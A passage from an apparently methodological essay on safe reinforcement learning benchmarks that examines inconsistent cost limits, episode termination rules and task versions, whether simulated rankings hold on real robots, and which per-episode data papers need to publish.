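Unlike the other four, GUARD has a target cost of zero. HASARD ranks algorithms much as CRAX does. Many readers encounter Bullet-Safety-Gym through DSRL, which uses eight of its tasks and sets the limits for them.

Most of these conditions are defaults that users can change. Researchers have scored Safety-Gymnasium tasks at limits of 10, 20, 25, 40, 80, 100 and 400. DSRL comes closest to a full scoring rule because it specifies the limits, the formulas and the returns that count as 0 and 1. Even so, the FOCAL paper uses a single limit and describes it as part of the standard protocol.

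Episode length also varies. Tetteh and Fleming describe an earlier paper that tested on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400-step episodes and a cost limit of 10. That limit allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe, the same share as a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. But the tail figures aren't comparable, because a bad episode has less time to accumulate cost, and the earlier paper averaged the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth.

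The rule for ending an episode matters just as much. OmniSafe's results include early-termination versions of PPO and TRPO, which end the episode when it reaches the cost limit. On five of eight navigation tasks, both versions have a cost of exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00. By far the most likely explanation is that the test episodes also stopped at the limit. If so, the table doesn't show how much cost these policies would incur in a full episode. On CarButton1, the early-termination version of PPO has a return of 4.47 and counts as safe, while PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 0.33 at a cost of 55.5. This comparison is fair if the real robot will also shut down at the limit. If the robot will keep going, the early-termination policies need to be tested without the cut-off.

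Without reading the code, it can be unclear even how cost is defined. For the velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the robot's speed, while Tetteh and Fleming describe it as 1 when the speed exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. OmniSafe's figures support the second definition, since unconstrained agents, which run as fast as they can, have costs of up to 960, or close to 1 for each of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

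A task can also change while its name stays nearly the same. When Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium from Safety Gym, they replaced the software that connects the tasks to the physics engine and adjusted the Point and Car robots, which had tended to oscillate. A PointGoal1 result from Safety Gym therefore comes from a slightly different robot than one from Safety-Gymnasium. Comparing results requires the version number as well as the task name.

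The release of results has improved more than the evaluation rules have. OmniSafe publishes its default settings, scripts, training curves, raw data and logs, along with a statistics tool. In its script, OmniSafe recommends training on CPUs instead of GPUs to match the published results as closely as possible. As written, the script doesn't reproduce the whole results table, because it lists five seeds and six velocity tasks but no navigation tasks. Ji and colleagues also provide access to the data behind their results.

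### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to complex real applications, and they leave the transfer of policies to physical robots for future work. Hardware trials by Mestres and colleagues show that such a transfer is possible, but one method's success on a robot does not show that a benchmark ranks methods correctly.

Testing whether a simulated ranking holds on a robot requires running several algorithms from the same benchmark on the same robot. Two are too few, because their order would match the simulated order half the time by chance. Five algorithms have 120 possible orders, so a complete match would be strong evidence that the ranking holds.

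Such a test takes many trials if the algorithms have similar violation rates. Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 435 trials per algorithm, assuming the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At five minutes per trial, including resetting the robot, that is about 36 hours per algorithm. These trials cover only one trained policy per algorithm.

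Some rankings may well change on hardware. Sensor noise sharply raised the failure rate of one policy that GS and colleagues tested. If noise affected another policy less, the two could easily switch ranks on a robot with imperfect sensors. Rankings can change even between two libraries in the same simulator, so a narrow lead in one benchmark table is weak evidence of how policies will rank on hardware.

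### The minimum published record

Many of the puzzles above would be resolved if papers published the data behind their averages. Which data a paper needs to include depends on the metrics in use. Individual episodes can't be recovered from an average, so papers need to report results for each episode.

| What to publish | What others can then calculate |
|---|---|
| Return and undiscounted cost of every test episode | Mean cost, violation rate, excess, CVaR and maximum, at any limit |
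| Training seed and layout seed of each episode | Intervals that treat runs correctly, comparisons on identical layouts |
| Length of each episode and the reason it ended | Cost per step, falls, episodes cut off at the limit |
| Task version, training limit and any limit supplied at test time | Results for each task-limit pair, normalised cost |
| The same data for every training episode, with its epoch and starting step | Cost rate, cumulative violation, violation frequency, recovery time |
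| Longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each episode | EMCC |
| Episodes of any reference policy, or the returns that count as 0 and 1 | Normalised return and normalised violation |

Researchers also need to record how they tested the policy, including whether it took its average action or sampled one, and how many settings they tried before choosing the one they report. Readers cannot work out the number of settings from the final runs.

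Storage is not a serious obstacle. The main CRAX comparison has 1,920 runs with 128 test episodes each, which makes about 246,000 rows, a small file. Training records are larger but still manageable. If each step's cost is 0 or 1, it can be stored in one bit, so the cost history of all 10.8 billion steps in the Safety Gym experiments would take about 1.4 gigabytes before compression. Researchers could also use that history to calculate metrics devised later, as long as those metrics depend only on when costs occurred.

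Publishing individual runs also removes small ambiguities. Tetteh and Fleming calculate standard deviations by dividing by the number of seeds, $N$, while many other researchers divide by $N - 1$. With three seeds, dividing by $N - 1$ gives a standard deviation 22% larger. Tetteh and Fleming state their choice, but a reader with the three values wouldn't need to know it.

Records can't show the results of experiments that nobody ran. For example, episodes from policies trained with a cost limit of 25 show how often an episode's cost exceeds 10, but not what the algorithm would have learned with a limit of 10. Similarly, a short training run can't show what would have happened after 35 million steps. With complete training records, however, readers can compare a long run with a short one at the same number of steps.

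### Common rules and the risk of tuning to them

Without common rules, researchers can choose the limit, the number of test episodes and the baselines that suit their method, even unintentionally. In the CarGoal1 results, for example, three of five baselines pass or fail depending on the limits. Common rules remove that choice, but they also let researchers tune their methods to a fixed test.

For example, Tetteh and Fleming generated their 100 fixed test layouts from consecutive, published seeds. This helps reproducibility, but it also lets somebody save 20 versions of a policy during training and report the one that does best on those layouts. If all 20 break the limit in 10% of episodes, and their results are independent, the best one will show a violation rate of about 5% on average. Testing that version on 100 new layouts would bring the estimate back to about 10% and take only 100 more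 episodes.

Cost limits pose the same problem, but varying them takes more compute. If every paper uses a limit of 25, developers will tune their methods to work at that value. A benchmark could keep 25 for comparison and add a second limit, drawn at random from a published range after developers have fixed their settings. For algorithms that must be retrained for each limit, this roughly doubles the compute an evaluation needs.

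Settings that vary by task are harder to regulate. OQ-SAC, the method that Tetteh and Fleming test, uses a multiplier fixed by hand for each task, ranging from 0.06 in PointGoal2 to 30 in Hopper. They disclose this, and the variation is reasonable because rewards are far larger in the running tasks. But a user with a new task has no such value to start from. A suite could require a single procedure for choosing settings on all tasks and include the training that procedure uses in the method's training total.

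Hidden layouts and limits have drawbacks too. Somebody has to run the tests, and outsiders can't check the results while the layouts are secret. Publishing each set after use and generating a new one for the next round would let outsiders check the results, but the rounds would differ slightly in difficulty. Rerunning a few old policies in each round would measure that difference.

Strict uniformity matters most for the rules of measurement, such as what counts as cost, when an episode ends and whether the policy is stochastic. Researchers gain nothing legitimate by varying these, and a mismatch can invalidate a comparison without anyone noticing. But users need algorithms that can cope with new layouts and safety limits, and a suite that occasionally changes them also tests for this.
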